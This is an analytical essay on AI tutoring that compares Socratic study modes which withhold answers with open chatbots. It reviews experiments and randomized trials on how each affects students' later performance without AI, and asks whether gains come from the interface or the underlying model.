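A Socratic mode that followed study mode's published rules would begin by asking how the student might start. If the student makes the common mistake of adding 25% of $60 to get $75, the mode asks what a 25% discount on a $75 coat would be, instead of correcting the answer. The student works out $18.75, sees that the coat would then sell for $56.25, and realises that $75 is wrong. The mode asks which price the shop took the 25% from. The student answers that it was the original price, so $60 must be the remaining 75%, then writes 0.75 ×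 *p* = 60 and finds that *p* is 80. The mode then sets a similar problem, a coat that costs $90 after 40% off, and the student solves it alone.

In a third possible approach, between the two, the assistant responds to the wrong guess by saying that 0.75 times the old price equals 60, then asks the student to finish.

| Piece of work | Ordinary assistant | Socratic mode | Assistant that supplies the equation |
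|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the first guess | Nobody | Student | Nobody |
| Seeing that the 25% is a share of the old price | AI | Student | AI |
| Writing the equation | AI | Student | AI |
| Doing the division | AI | Student | Student |
| Solving a new problem | Nobody | Student | Nobody |

The assistant in the right-hand column withholds the final answer, but the student reaches it with a single division that a calculator could have done. How much of the reasoning a mode leaves to the user therefore matters more than whether it withholds the answer. The Socratic version also takes several exchanges where the ordinary assistant needs one, and a student with a deadline will notice the delay.

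### Hints that do the work

Giving away too much is also the best-documented failure in use. Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT's Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026), an educator's account of testing the tool, found study mode good at specific maths questions, where it caught a deliberate mistake in scientific notation and explained the correction. It did worse with an argument essay. When the reviewer chose to argue that social media harms society, study mode listed common criticisms to choose from without asking why, then offered a thesis sentence with three blanks to fill in. When the reviewer submitted an opening paragraph, it returned a rewritten version as an example, which many students would copy.

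This is one person's experience, but there is a plausible reason why this kind of tutoring works less well for essays than for algebra. A maths problem breaks into steps with definite answers, so a tutor can ask about one step without revealing the next. In an essay, choosing the points is most of the thinking, and almost any concrete suggestion does part of that thinking for the writer.

Another risk is asking too much at once, since a student who faces four questions may answer the easiest and skip the rest. Study mode's published instructions tell the model in three places to ask only one question at a time, and the help page suggests that users request this too. Edutopia's reviewer was instead overwhelmed by a long answer, when a question about calculus produced the equivalent of two pages of dense textbook prose. The tutor also sometimes implied that the reviewer had mastered material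 they clearly had not. Asking it to slow down helped, but a struggling student may not know to do that.

### The harm from answers on demand

The case for accepting these drawbacks rests on what happens to people who get answers immediately. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomized experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, everyone worked through 15 fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12, preloaded with the solutions so that typing "answer?" was enough to get one. The sidebar was then removed without warning for the last three problems. The control group never had AI. There was no penalty for skipping a problem or getting it wrong, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

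The second experiment repeated the first with a pretest, and the third used reading comprehension questions from SAT practice material (the SAT is a US college entrance test). These are the results on the final three questions, which everyone answered without AI.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved (AI group / control) | Skipped (AI group / control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 307 | 57% / 73% | 20% / 11% |
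| Fractions with pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

Every difference is statistically significant except the one in skipping in the second experiment. The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm because Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed a quarter of the control group but only 3% of the AI group, whose weaker members could pass by using the AI's answers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and fixed it in the second experiment by using the pretest to decide whom to exclude. The gap in solving then fell from 16 points to 6.

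The evidence that people solve fewer problems once they lose the AI is therefore stronger than the evidence that they give up sooner. The reading result supports both claims, although the researchers also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip in that experiment. In the fraction experiments, pay did not depend on correct answers, and people with more at stake might persist longer.

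Liu and colleagues describe the effect as erosion, but people in the AI group could also have done worse because they missed the practice, without losing any ability. By the time of the test, the control group had solved 11 or 12 fraction problems unaided, while many people in the AI group had typed requests for answers. Either way, a product that supplies answers leaves its users less prepared to work alone.

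After the second experiment, people in the AI group reported how they had used it.

| Reported use | Share of the AI group | Solved without AI | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | not given |
| Control group | n/a | 77% | 7% |

People who asked for hints did about as well as the control group, which is encouraging for modes that withhold answers. But participants chose how to use the AI, and those who ignored it outscored the control group by 12 points even though neither group had any help. The non-users must have differed from the control group in some other way, perhaps in confidence or diligence, and the people who asked for hints may have differed in the same way. Pretest scores were similar across the groups, but the pretest had only three easy problems, so it could not reveal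 much.

Most people took the answers when they could, which is a problem for any mode that users can turn off. Liu and colleagues doubt that Socratic AI can help more than marginally, and call such fixes "band-aids" because users are still tempted to hand work over. They want developers to train AI systems to support users' long-term ability, as a good mentor does by knowing when not to help.

### Habits that preserve learning

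In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an experiment from Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once that none of them knew. Half had an AI assistant that would write correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the widest gap on questions about finding faults in code. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

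The researchers watched recordings of the AI group and sorted people by how they had worked. Average quiz scores were below 40% for people who had the AI write everything, who started alone but gradually handed the work over, or who relied on it to fix their errors. Averages were 65% or higher for people who asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves, who asked for an explanation along with each piece of code, or who had the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result.

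People who asked only conceptual questions were also the second fastest, behind only those who delegated everything. If that held more widely, withholding code would slow people down less than critics fear. But each pattern included only two to seven people, who had again chosen it themselves. Keen learners may be the ones who ask conceptual questions, and they would do well on the quiz anyway.

In both of the other successful patterns, the AI supplied the code, which weakens the case for strict withholding. On this evidence, people can learn from a full answer if they then work to understand it. A mode that gives the answer and then questions the user about it might teach as much as one that withholds it, with less frustration.

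### Questions about arguments

Danry and colleagues (2023) applied the idea outside education in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*. They asked 204 people to judge whether socially divisive statements were logically sound. Some participants had no help, some saw the AI's explanation of its verdict, and some saw the same information as a question. For example, if the statement were that immigrants are dangerous because one immigrant committed a robbery, the explanation would be that a single case doesn't support a claim about a whole group. The question would be whether one person's crime tells us what the rest of the group is like.

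People who saw questions were significantly better at recognising flawed statements than people who saw explanations or had no help, even though the AI was always right and following its explanations would have worked well. One likely reason is that readers can skim an explanation, whereas a question makes them draw the last inference themselves. People may also resist a machine that tells them they are wrong about politics more than one that asks them questions.

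These questions leave the reader much less to work out than the coat problem does. The question about the robbery shows readers where to look and lets them guess the expected answer. The AI also made no mistakes in the experiment, so the results cannot show what such questions do when the AI has misjudged the argument.

### A tutor that already has a conclusion

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates asks an uneducated slave boy how to draw a square with twice the area of another. The boy doubles the sides, sees that this gives four times the area, and after more questions agrees that the new square should be built on the diagonal of the old one. Socrates claims to have taught him nothing, although he introduced the diagonal himself and many of his questions need only a yes. The lesson still works because the boy can count the triangles in the drawing and see for himself that the answer is right.

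Suppose a Socratic AI discusses whether a city should ban cars from its centre and leads every user to conclude that it should. It never states an opinion. It asks what exhaust fumes do to children's lungs and how much space parked cars take up, but not how a plumber would get to work. Each user ends up putting the conclusion and reasons for it into words.

Users who reason by answering an AI's questions arguably exercise more judgment than people who read an editorial and agree. They can defend their view and may remember the argument better. One objection is that whoever chooses the questions also decides which considerations come up, and users will have little idea of what they were not asked. An editorial states its position, so readers can discount it. Zheng's participants overlooked mistakes more often in the parts of a plan that the AI had asked them about, so being asked many questions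 may make people think the subject has been covered.

Students who reach the same conclusion have not necessarily been steered, since every student should find that the coat cost $80. A better test would randomly assign users to an AI that questions them towards the ban or one that questions them away from it, and would base the questions in some conversations on a false premise. If 80% of users followed a sound line of questions and 30% followed one based on the false premise, they would be relying heavily on their own judgment. If 80% followed both, the questions would be steering them, however thoughtful the conversations felt.

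For open questions like the car ban, a designer could have the AI first ask for the user's view and reasons, then raise the best objection to that view, and give its own view when asked. Study mode did none of this for Edutopia's reviewer on the social media essay, and listed criticisms before asking anything about the reviewer's reasons. A company that only wanted agreement would have little reason to add these steps, because each one gives users another chance to reach a different conclusion.

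## Trials of withheld against open answers

The persistence experiments by Liu, Christian and colleagues found harm from answers on demand, but no group used an AI that withheld answers, so the experiments cannot show that withholding is better. To test that, researchers have to give some people an AI that withholds answers and others one that answers freely, then test everyone without AI. Few trials do this, and those that do tend to change something else as well.

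### What each comparison can show

Suppose two schools test an AI tutor that gives only hints, and students later sit an exam without AI.

| Average exam score | No AI | Open chatbot | Tutor that withholds answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First school | 60 | 52 | 60 |
| Second school | 60 | 68 | 68 |

At the first school, withholding answers raises scores by 8 points compared with the open chatbot, because it prevents all the harm the open chatbot does. At the second, withholding makes no difference, because students gain just as much when the model answers freely. A researcher who left out the open chatbot would see no gain at the first school and an 8-point gain at the second, and would misjudge the effect of withholding at both.

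Comparing an AI tutor with no AI shows whether the whole product is worth having, which a school needs to know before buying it. To show that the interface itself helps, a trial must compare two interfaces to the same model.

### Hints in Turkish classrooms

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial, which tested GPT-4 on nearly a thousand Turkish students in grades nine to eleven in autumn 2023. After a teacher reviewed a maths lesson, each class practised in one of three ways, assigned at random. One group had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another had GPT Tutor, the same model with input from teachers and instructions to give hints rather than answers. The third had only textbooks and notes. Everyone then took an exam on the topic without AI.

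Students did this in four 90-minute practice sessions on different topics. An early version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that the sessions made up about 15% of the curriculum in each grade.

| Compared with students who had no AI | Practice, with AI | Exam, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% better | 17% worse |
| GPT Tutor | 127% better | About the same |

The safeguards removed most of the harm but produced no gain over practising alone, even though students with GPT Tutor solved more than twice as many practice problems as students without AI. According to The Hechinger Report's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* (2024), students with GPT Base did not realise it had made them learn less, and those with GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done significantly better on the exam.

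Contractor and Reyes (2026) review trials of this kind in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They put the gap in exam scores between the two AI groups at 0.18 standard deviations in GPT Tutor's favour, which would move a student from the middle of a group of 100 to about 57th from the bottom.

GPT Base and GPT Tutor differed in more than whether they withheld answers. GPT-4 got only about half of the practice problems right, taking a wrong approach to 42% of them and making arithmetic mistakes in 8%. The researchers gave GPT Tutor the correct solutions, which minimized such errors, but GPT Base did not have them. Students with GPT Base could therefore have done worse because they relied on the chatbot or because it taught them wrong methods.

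Bastani and her colleagues favour the first explanation, that students relied on the chatbot, because students often just asked it for the answer. Those requests don't show how much of the 17% loss came from this reliance. A fourth group, given an open chatbot that also had the solutions, would have separated the two causes. The persistence experiments partly fill this gap, because their assistant had the solutions and still left people worse off.

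### Delayed access in Berlin, scaffolding in Munich

In a laboratory experiment, Fischer, Rau and Rilke gave 334 university students material to study for an economics exam and rewarded good results. According to 190researchblog, in *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning*, one group had only the textbook and two others also had a GPT-4 tutor. One of these two groups could use the tutor throughout, while the other had to read for ten minutes first, a timed delay like those described earlier.

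The open tutor raised scores by 0.34 standard deviations over the textbook alone. The delayed tutor raised them by 0.13, which was not significant. Delaying the AI removed more than half of the benefit, the reverse of the Turkish result.

The group with the open AI tutor also significantly outperformed the group with the delayed one, by 0.21 standard deviations according to the abstract of Fischer, Rau and Rilke's paper. Since the groups seem to have differed only in when they could use the tutor, the delay is the likely cause.

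The delay may have hurt because, in a session of fixed length, ten minutes of waiting left ten fewer minutes with a helpful tutor. The usual argument for a delay is that students with an AI at hand will skip the reading, but Fischer and colleagues concluded that tutoring did not reduce reading effort, so these students may not have needed the delay.

In a trial with 452 students at the Technical University of Munich, Bassner and colleagues compared a scaffolded tutor, which guides students through a task in stages, with unrestricted ChatGPT and with no AI. Contractor and Reyes report that knowledge gains with the scaffolded tutor were indistinguishable from gains with ChatGPT. In Berlin, by contrast, the AI groups differed measurably.

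The Munich result is weaker evidence of equality than it sounds. With about 150 students in each group, the uncertainty (standard error) in the difference between two groups is about √(2/150), or 0.12 standard deviations. A difference has to be roughly twice that, about 0.23, to be statistically significant. Adjusting for students' prior knowledge can lower that threshold, but a trial of this size could still easily miss a true gain of 0.2. The result does make a very large advantage unlikely, and a company that promises one would have to explain why it did not appear in Munich.

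### Steering students who use the same tool

Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that randomly steered some learners towards a particular way of using the same AI tool. Two are the Turkish and Munich trials. Three others are by Hou and colleagues, Franco and colleagues, and Kreijkes and colleagues. *Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026) describes the sixth, which took place in Chile.

| Experiment | How it steered learners | Effect on later test scores (standard deviations) |
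|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | A tutoring prompt that withholds answers | +0.18 |
| Bassner and colleagues | A scaffolded tutor | No distinguishable difference |
| Hou and colleagues | A structured sequence of prompts | +0.78 |
| Gallegos | Written guidance | +0.22 |
| Franco and colleagues | Written guidance | No gain |
| Kreijkes and colleagues | A requirement to take notes | +0.13 to +0.14 |

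Four of the six trials found a gain, but the last three in the table did not test withholding answers. In those, the researchers changed what students were told or had to do, which can work even if the AI still answers everything. The effect sizes also vary too much for an average to mean much. Hou's 0.78 is especially hard to take at face value, because Contractor and Reyes cite a median effect of 0.10 across 747 randomised trials of educational programmes.

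Their list omits the Berlin trial, although it gave both AI groups a tutor based on GPT-4. The restricted group in that trial scored significantly lower.

The Chilean trial placed no restrictions on the AI. Gallegos built an assistant for a demanding econometrics course from ten semesters of lecture notes, problem sets, exams and solutions. It ran on the free version of ChatGPT, and every student could use it. Before the midterm, a random third of the students received three messages encouraging them to try it. Use rose by 11 percentage points, from 51%, but grades rose by 0.05 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

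Before the final exam, Gallegos drew new groups and sent half the students three emails about how to use the assistant. The emails recommended working through problems step by step, as with a tutor, asking for practice questions and feedback, and verifying answers. Final exam grades rose by 0.22 standard deviations, though the plausible range is wide, from about 0.02 to 0.41. The share of students who passed rose by 13 points from 65%.

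The gain appeared on questions that required written reasoning. Business students who received the guidance scored 5 points higher on the written part of their exam, where the others averaged about 35, but their multiple-choice scores hardly changed. This fits the explanation that guided students had practised reasoning, although Gallegos notes that the emails may also have changed how students studied in general. Guided students also used the assistant more often, about four times on average compared with about three, so they may have benefited from using it more as well as using it better.

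The Chilean result gives designers reason to doubt that they need to withhold full solutions. Students who could ask for one at any time still learned more once someone told them what else to ask for. Franco's written guidance, however, did not raise exam scores, even though it led students to paste in fewer questions.

### Trials without an open chatbot

OpenAI's trial of its own study mode, which works through custom instructions to the ordinary model, did not include a group using the ordinary model without those instructions, so it cannot show whether the instructions themselves helped. More than 300 college students prepared for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. The control group used Google Search, YouTube and similar resources, with AI-generated overviews switched off. Two other groups used versions of study mode that guided students in slightly different ways, in sessions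 of nominally 40 minutes.

In neuroscience, students with study mode scored slightly higher, but the difference could have been chance, and technical problems had cut into their studying time. In microeconomics, they scored about 15% higher than the control group, equivalent to a rise from 60 to 69 on a 100-point exam. Both versions showed a similar gain. OpenAI counted everyone it offered study mode, whether or not they used it much, so the figures describe what a school might gain by offering it.

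The early results support the claim that, in one of two subjects, students did better with study mode than with web search and videos. OpenAI draws the broader conclusion that the results support a "pedagogically aligned" style of interaction, but ordinary ChatGPT might have done as well, and Contractor and Reyes give a reason to take that possibility seriously.

Their own experiment, at Middlebury College in the United States, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half could use any AI tool, with a ChatGPT account already open on the screen, and the rest could use none. Everyone then took a test without AI. Students who had been allowed AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on average, so plain ChatGPT led to better scores than no AI in a setting much like OpenAI's. A week later the gain was 0.21 standard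 deviations, just short of conventional statistical significance.

Part of the immediate gain may not reflect learning, because students with AI were more likely to break the rules of the first test. The gain falls to 0.15 when the students who admitted this are excluded. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, so the later result is more reliable.

How students used ChatGPT seemed to matter. Contractor and Reyes classified 61% of those who used it as working with the AI, mainly to have concepts explained, and 9% as having it do the work. The rest mostly did both. The few who had it do the work at first submitted much better essays than students without AI, but a week later their essays were no better. Students chose how to use it, so differences between them could partly explain the pattern.

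OpenAI also announced a much larger study with the University of Tartu and researchers at Stanford, involving nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18 over several months. The study aims to validate a set of measures that track learning over time. The announcement gives no results, and the design it describes has no group assigned to ordinary ChatGPT. The large sample could detect small effects, but without that group the study would not show whether study mode adds anything to the model it runs on.

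Several other trials did not include an open chatbot, so they cannot isolate the effect of withholding answers. For example, a Cambridge trial with 149 students compared Khanmigo Lite, a version of Khan Academy's AI tutor, with human tutors and web search. This design can show whether an AI tutor is a good substitute for a person or a search engine.

In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, Google's LearnLM team and Eedi (2025) describe a trial they ran with 165 students in five UK secondary schools. Expert tutors checked every message from a model with extra training in teaching, and revised any they wouldn't have sent themselves. Students who chatted with the model did at least as well as those who chatted with human tutors.

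At Harvard, 194 physics students took one lesson with a purpose-built AI tutor and another in class. Their median test score was 4.5 after the AI lesson and 3.5 after the class, according to Playtech's *AI la facultate*, a Romanian news report. The AI lesson took about 49 minutes, compared with 60 for the class. The tutor organised the material in stages and responded to each student's answers, and either feature might explain the gain.

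*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) found the largest gain over a whole term. Most instructors required students to attempt problems before getting answers, and exam scores were 0.32 standard deviations higher than in classes that had not yet adopted the AI tools. *StudentBench* (2026) addresses a separate question by varying the model behind the tutor.

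Guided use of an ordinary chatbot does not always beat no AI. UMass Amherst reports on two sections of an economics course, one where 29 students could use AI with structured guidance and one where 28 students could not use AI. The AI section was more engaged and confident, but its exam scores were no higher. With groups this small, the difference would need to be about half a standard deviation to be statistically significant, so a gain as large as the one in Chile would probably have gone undetected.

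### The assistant that most students ignored

In trials in ordinary courses, students may not use the tool, a problem that laboratory trials mostly avoid. In autumn 2025, the University of Maryland tested its Virtual Study Assistant before deciding whether to offer it in every course. Jing Liu, the education researcher who led the trial, randomly assigned 15 of 30 professors to add the assistant to their classes, while the other 15 taught the same courses without it (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*).

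The assistant ran on GPT-4o. Clark, Engelberg and colleagues (2026) describe it in *AI, AI Everywhere, and Not a Chance to Think* as part of the university's online course platform, with responses tailored to course material. The university expected students to use it for practice quizzes and feedback, but apparently left that choice to them. This fits an open assistant with a restricted set of sources better than a Socratic mode. The trial therefore tested the effect of giving a class a course assistant, and it shows little about withholding answers.

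Grades and engagement fell in classes with the assistant. According to Playtech, final grades fell by a statistically significant 4.12 points out of 100 in a comparison of 1,353 students taking the same courses, while the 2.88-point drop across all 2,379 students was not significant. Students with the assistant were less active on the course platform, but they handed in about as many assignments, about as punctually. Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026) adds that grades and engagement fell more among first-generation students, and that students may have gone to office hours less.

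Only 14.63% of students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40% of those used it once. Of the 3,460 requests they made, 73.8% asked for direct answers, explanations or solutions, and 0.7% asked for feedback on the student's own work. These figures do not establish that the assistant harmed students by answering their questions, as GPT Base may have done in Turkey.

It is almost impossible that use of the assistant caused the whole 4.12-point drop. Only 14.63% of students used it, so each of them would have had to lose about 28 points on average (4.12 ÷ 0.1463). The smaller, nonsignificant drop would still require a loss of about 20 points each. A tool that many people opened once can't plausibly have had that effect. Either its presence changed the behaviour of students who never used it, or something other than the assistant lowered the grades.

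Jennifer King Rice, the university's provost and the study's senior author, suggests that offering an assistant may have signalled that AI was acceptable and so led students to use ChatGPT and other tools. That would explain how the assistant affected students who ignored it, but the trial did not test this explanation. Students in both groups could use such tools anyway.

Chance is another possible explanation, because the trial randomised professors, not students. Suppose professors' class averages typically vary by 5 points because of differences in teaching or grading. Two random groups of 15 professors would then typically differ by nearly 2 points (5 × √(2/15)) even if the assistant had no effect. Comparing classes in the same course removes some of this variation but leaves fewer professors to compare. Final grades are also a rougher measure of unassisted performance than the supervised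 exams in Li's trial, because they depend on each professor's marking and may include work that students did with AI.

The result remains a useful warning to universities that plan to switch on an assistant and leave students to discover its best features.

### Why the trials disagree

Open chatbots lowered later scores in Turkey but raised them in Berlin and at Middlebury. Restrictions helped in Turkey, made no measurable difference in Munich and hurt in Berlin. The trials differed in many ways, and researchers have tested only a few of those differences as explanations.

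How students use the AI is the best-tested factor. Gallegos randomly varied the guidance students received and kept the assistant the same, so the difference in exam scores came from the guidance, whichever habits it changed. This also helps explain why results vary so much across trials that only give students access, since each student then chooses how to use the tool.

The task may matter as much, though this is a guess. Students practise maths by working out answers, so an AI that supplies the answers removes the practice. A student reading about gene editing, however, can learn directly from the AI's explanation. At Middlebury, students with AI spent about 5 percentage points less of their time on writing and 4 points more on reading and searching, which suggests that the AI partly replaced work that taught them less. An open chatbot might therefore harm algebra practice but help with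 background reading. Testing this would require giving the same students both kinds of task, with open and withheld answers for each.

The chatbot's errors could instead explain the Turkish result. A chatbot that gets half of the problems wrong may do harm that a more accurate one would not, whatever its interface.

Some of the harm may also come from students studying less because AI lets them finish sooner. Contractor and Reyes ruled this out by giving everyone the same 35 minutes, and found a gain. They also cite a study of Chinese secondary students by Strömberg and colleagues, in which AI lowered exam scores mainly for those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who took as long as students without AI scored the same. The students in that study chose their own pace, so the fastest may have been the least interested to begin with. Shorter study time cannot explain all of the harm,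 because students in Turkey had set practice sessions and GPT Base still left them worse off.

The length of a trial does not predict its result. Li's and Maryland's trials both followed classes for whole terms and had opposite results. Most trials comparing open and withheld answers lasted hours or days, too short to tell whether students tire of a tutor that won't answer or become better at using it.

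The evidence on stakes is thinner. Students in Berlin and at Middlebury could earn rewards for good scores, whereas participation in OpenAI's trial was not tied to exam performance. Gallegos suggests that encouragement may have failed before the midterm partly because that exam mattered less to students than the final. But the messages also changed between the two exams, so the trial cannot separate the effect of higher stakes from that of better advice.

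Whether students can switch to other tools may be the difference between these trials that matters most for products, but none of them varied it at random. In a supervised room, a student whose tutor withholds answers has to think or give up. In Chile, about 95% of students used other AI tools for studying, and Maryland's students could open ChatGPT or Gemini at any time. When students have these alternatives, a product that withholds answers may teach those who stay and lose those who most need the restriction. Comparing everyone who was offered the product would then show a small effect even if the design worked well for the people who used it.

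Teachers can increase use by assigning the work. Barshay describes another of Jing Liu's studies, in which 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona had access to Goblins, a maths website with an AI tutor, and teachers chose the problems. Half of the students solved at least two problems a week, compared with the 5% or so who use a tool as intended, according to a common rule of thumb in education technology. Those who did so scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on the year-end test than similar students who used the site less or not at all. The study did not assign use at random, so the extra practice may not have caused the difference. Only 6% of students used the site for half an hour or more a week.

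A direct test would give some classes a tutor that withholds answers, with the option to switch to an open chatbot, and others the same tutor without that option. A third group would use an open version of the same model, with the same solutions and course material. Each group would need roughly 390 students for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.2 standard deviations, about the size found in Turkey and Chile. Assigning whole classes rather than individual students would require more, since students who share a teacher tend to have similar scores.

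## Whether the effect comes from the interface or the model

Companies that sell augmenting products, in which a person makes the decision or does the work with AI help, need more than a trial in which their interface does better. The claim that their advantage does not depend on the underlying model combines three separate claims:

- The design changes results when the model stays the same.
- The gain survives when the model improves.
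- Rivals who use the same model cannot obtain the gain.

The argument for a model-independent edge needs all of them, and runs roughly like this:

1. People do better with an augmenting design than with a plain interface to the same model.
2. They still do better by a useful margin after a stronger model replaces the old one.
3. Rivals cannot reproduce the design, or cannot make it work as well.
4. So the product stays ahead of its rivals, whichever model each of them uses.

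The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a rival might put a plain interface on a better model. If the design adds 5 points to users' exam scores, the product stays ahead of a rival whose better model adds 2 points but falls behind one whose model adds 8. Testing the argument therefore requires evidence about the size of both the model's effect and the design's.

"Design" is also a loose term, because a tutoring product has several parts. It has a model, perhaps with extra training in teaching, and instructions for that model. It may also give the model context, such as worked solutions or a record of the student's mistakes. Software around the chat decides things like which problem comes next, and sometimes teachers choose the material or check the messages. Any of these could produce good results, but only some of them are part of the interface.

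Whether rivals can copy a design depends more on markets than on how users behave, but experiments can test the other two premises.

### Different models in one plain tutor

The largest test of how much the model matters is *StudentBench*, which Handshake AI funded and published in September 2026. The company recruited 2,383 adults, mostly aged 18 to 24. Each took a practice section of the GRE, the US graduate school entrance exam, in maths or verbal reasoning. They then spent an hour with an AI tutor, with a human tutor on a video call, or watching unrelated educational videos, and afterwards took a matched test without help. Everyone was paid $50 for a session, whatever their score.

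The software randomly assigned students to the available AI tutors and did not tell them which model they had. Within each subject, every tutor ran on the same two sets of instructions, one for planning the lesson and one for teaching it. The twelve tutors used in both subjects ranged from Gemma 4 31B, a small open model that cost about 7 cents a session to run, to GPT-5.5 Pro, which cost about $21.

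| Hour spent with | Sessions | Average gain in score (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, most reasoning (highest AI gain) | 158 | 16.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 162 | 15.7 |
| Opus 4.8, reasoning off | 157 | 13.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 159 | 13.1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (lowest AI gain) | 168 | 12.1 |
| Human tutor | 140 | 14.9 |
| Unrelated videos | 190 | 7.8 |

The researchers detected no difference among the twelve AI tutors (*p* = 0.755). The tutors' averages ranged from 12.1 to 16.0, a spread of 3.9 points. Twelve equally good tutors would typically show about that much spread by chance, given the uncertainty in each average (a standard error of about 1.2 points).

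That doesn't prove the tutors were equally good. A gap between two tutors would be statistically significant only if it exceeded about 3.3 points, and AI tutoring as a whole beat the videos by only about 6. A stronger model could add a point or two without producing a significant difference in this study.

Still, when experienced GRE tutors compared the lesson plans without knowing which model wrote them, they clearly preferred one model's plans over the other's for most pairs of models. They particularly liked the plans from Anthropic's Opus models, yet Opus 5 ranked tenth of the twelve models in how much its students learned. Experts' opinions of a lesson plan seem to be a weak guide to how much students learn from an hour of tutoring.

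Practice may explain why the choice of model mattered so little. In the maths sessions, students who solved ten more practice problems gained about 5.6 points more, though keener students may have both solved more problems and learned more. The study had no group that worked through problems alone. If most of the gain came from an hour of practice with feedback, any competent tutor would produce it.

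This supports half of the model-independence argument. It suggests that a rival's better model adds little in this kind of tutoring, so a good design would not have to add much to stay ahead. But the main study tested only one design, and even its short instructions told the tutors not to hand over answers, so it had no ordinary chatbot for comparison.

Handshake's side experiments leave it unclear whether more detailed instructions help. In a maths pilot, the detailed instructions told the tutor to get an attempt from the student before giving hints and to have students find their own mistakes. Students gained 8.9 points with these instructions and 14.3 with the short ones. Later, with two newer models, the detailed instructions did better, by 3.6 and 4.6 points after adjustment. None of these differences was significant after adjustment, and the later groups took part at different times.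 The possible effects of the instructions and the model are about the same size, and the study couldn't estimate either precisely.

### One chatbot, two orders of problems

In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the chatbot the same and changed part of the system around it. They ran a five-month Python course for students at ten high schools in Taipei. The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 students who took part, excluding those who dropped out, were flagged for cheating, or took a version of the course that was not comparable.

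Everyone had the same lectures and the same AI tutor, which avoided giving answers until a student had made a substantial effort. The page also blocked copying and pasting. Half of the students worked through problems in a fixed order, from easy to hard. For the other half, a separate algorithm chose each problem in three steps:

1. It estimated where the student started, how good they could become, and how fast they learned, using a survey and their earlier work.
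2. After each problem, it revised the estimate. A language model supplied some of the evidence by counting the student's serious attempts and rating how productively they had used the chatbot.
3. It simulated many possible sequences of problems at four levels of difficulty, picked the sequence that led to the best predicted performance, and set the first problem in it.

On a written exam with no devices, students with the personalised order scored 0.15 standard deviations higher (plausible range about 0.02 to 0.28). Beginners gained 0.22, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing.

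Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but students with the personalised order spent longer on them. They practised for about an hour per module, compared with half an hour or less for the others, according to The Hechinger Report's *The quest to build a better AI tutor*. Chung and colleagues attribute nearly all of the gain to extra time and extra attempts, but caution that they did not assign study time at random. They also write that the gain required no more instruction time, which is true of the lessons, but the students spent more time on their own work.

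This means the algorithm probably worked by holding students' attention. A company could still count that as a success, since it is hard to get people to practise longer by choice. But holding attention could be harder with other students. The Taipei students had volunteered for a course that led to a certificate they could use in college applications, and The Hechinger Report notes that many were highly motivated.

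This is the cleanest evidence that design changes results when the model stays the same. Both groups had a tutor that withheld answers, so the comparison does not test that feature. The Hechinger Report also points out that tutoring software was choosing students' next problems before chatbots existed. It estimated what a student knew and picked problems accordingly, and rigorous studies found that well-designed versions improved learning, although many students did not want to use them. Because the effect existed before language models, it cannot depend much on which one a product uses.

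### A model trained to teach

With LearnLM, Google instead changed the model itself, starting from Gemini 2.0 Flash. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports a 165-pupil trial of LearnLM that Google ran with Eedi. When pupils got a maths question wrong, 91 of them saw a pre-written hint and the other 74 chatted with a tutor. For each chat session, the platform chose at random whether a human tutor wrote the messages or LearnLM drafted them for a human tutor to check.

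| Support after a mistake | Right on the first question of the next topic |
|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, with a human tutor checking | 66.2% |

The 5.5-point lead over human tutors is uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. Even if it is real, the trial doesn't show whether LearnLM's training produced it, because no group used ordinary Gemini with the same instructions, context and supervision. The instructions told LearnLM to ask pupils Socratic questions without revealing the answer, and the platform supplied the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it. The instructions, the context or the supervision could have produced the lead instead.

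In Black Enterprise's *AI Tutors, With A Little Human Help, Offer ‘Reliable’ Instruction, Study Finds* (2026), Eedi's chief impact officer, Bibi Groot, credits detailed data on what pupils had studied over the previous 20 weeks, which she says an off-the-shelf model lacks. That is plausible, but it is a company's account of its own strength, and an off-the-shelf model could use the same data if someone supplied it.

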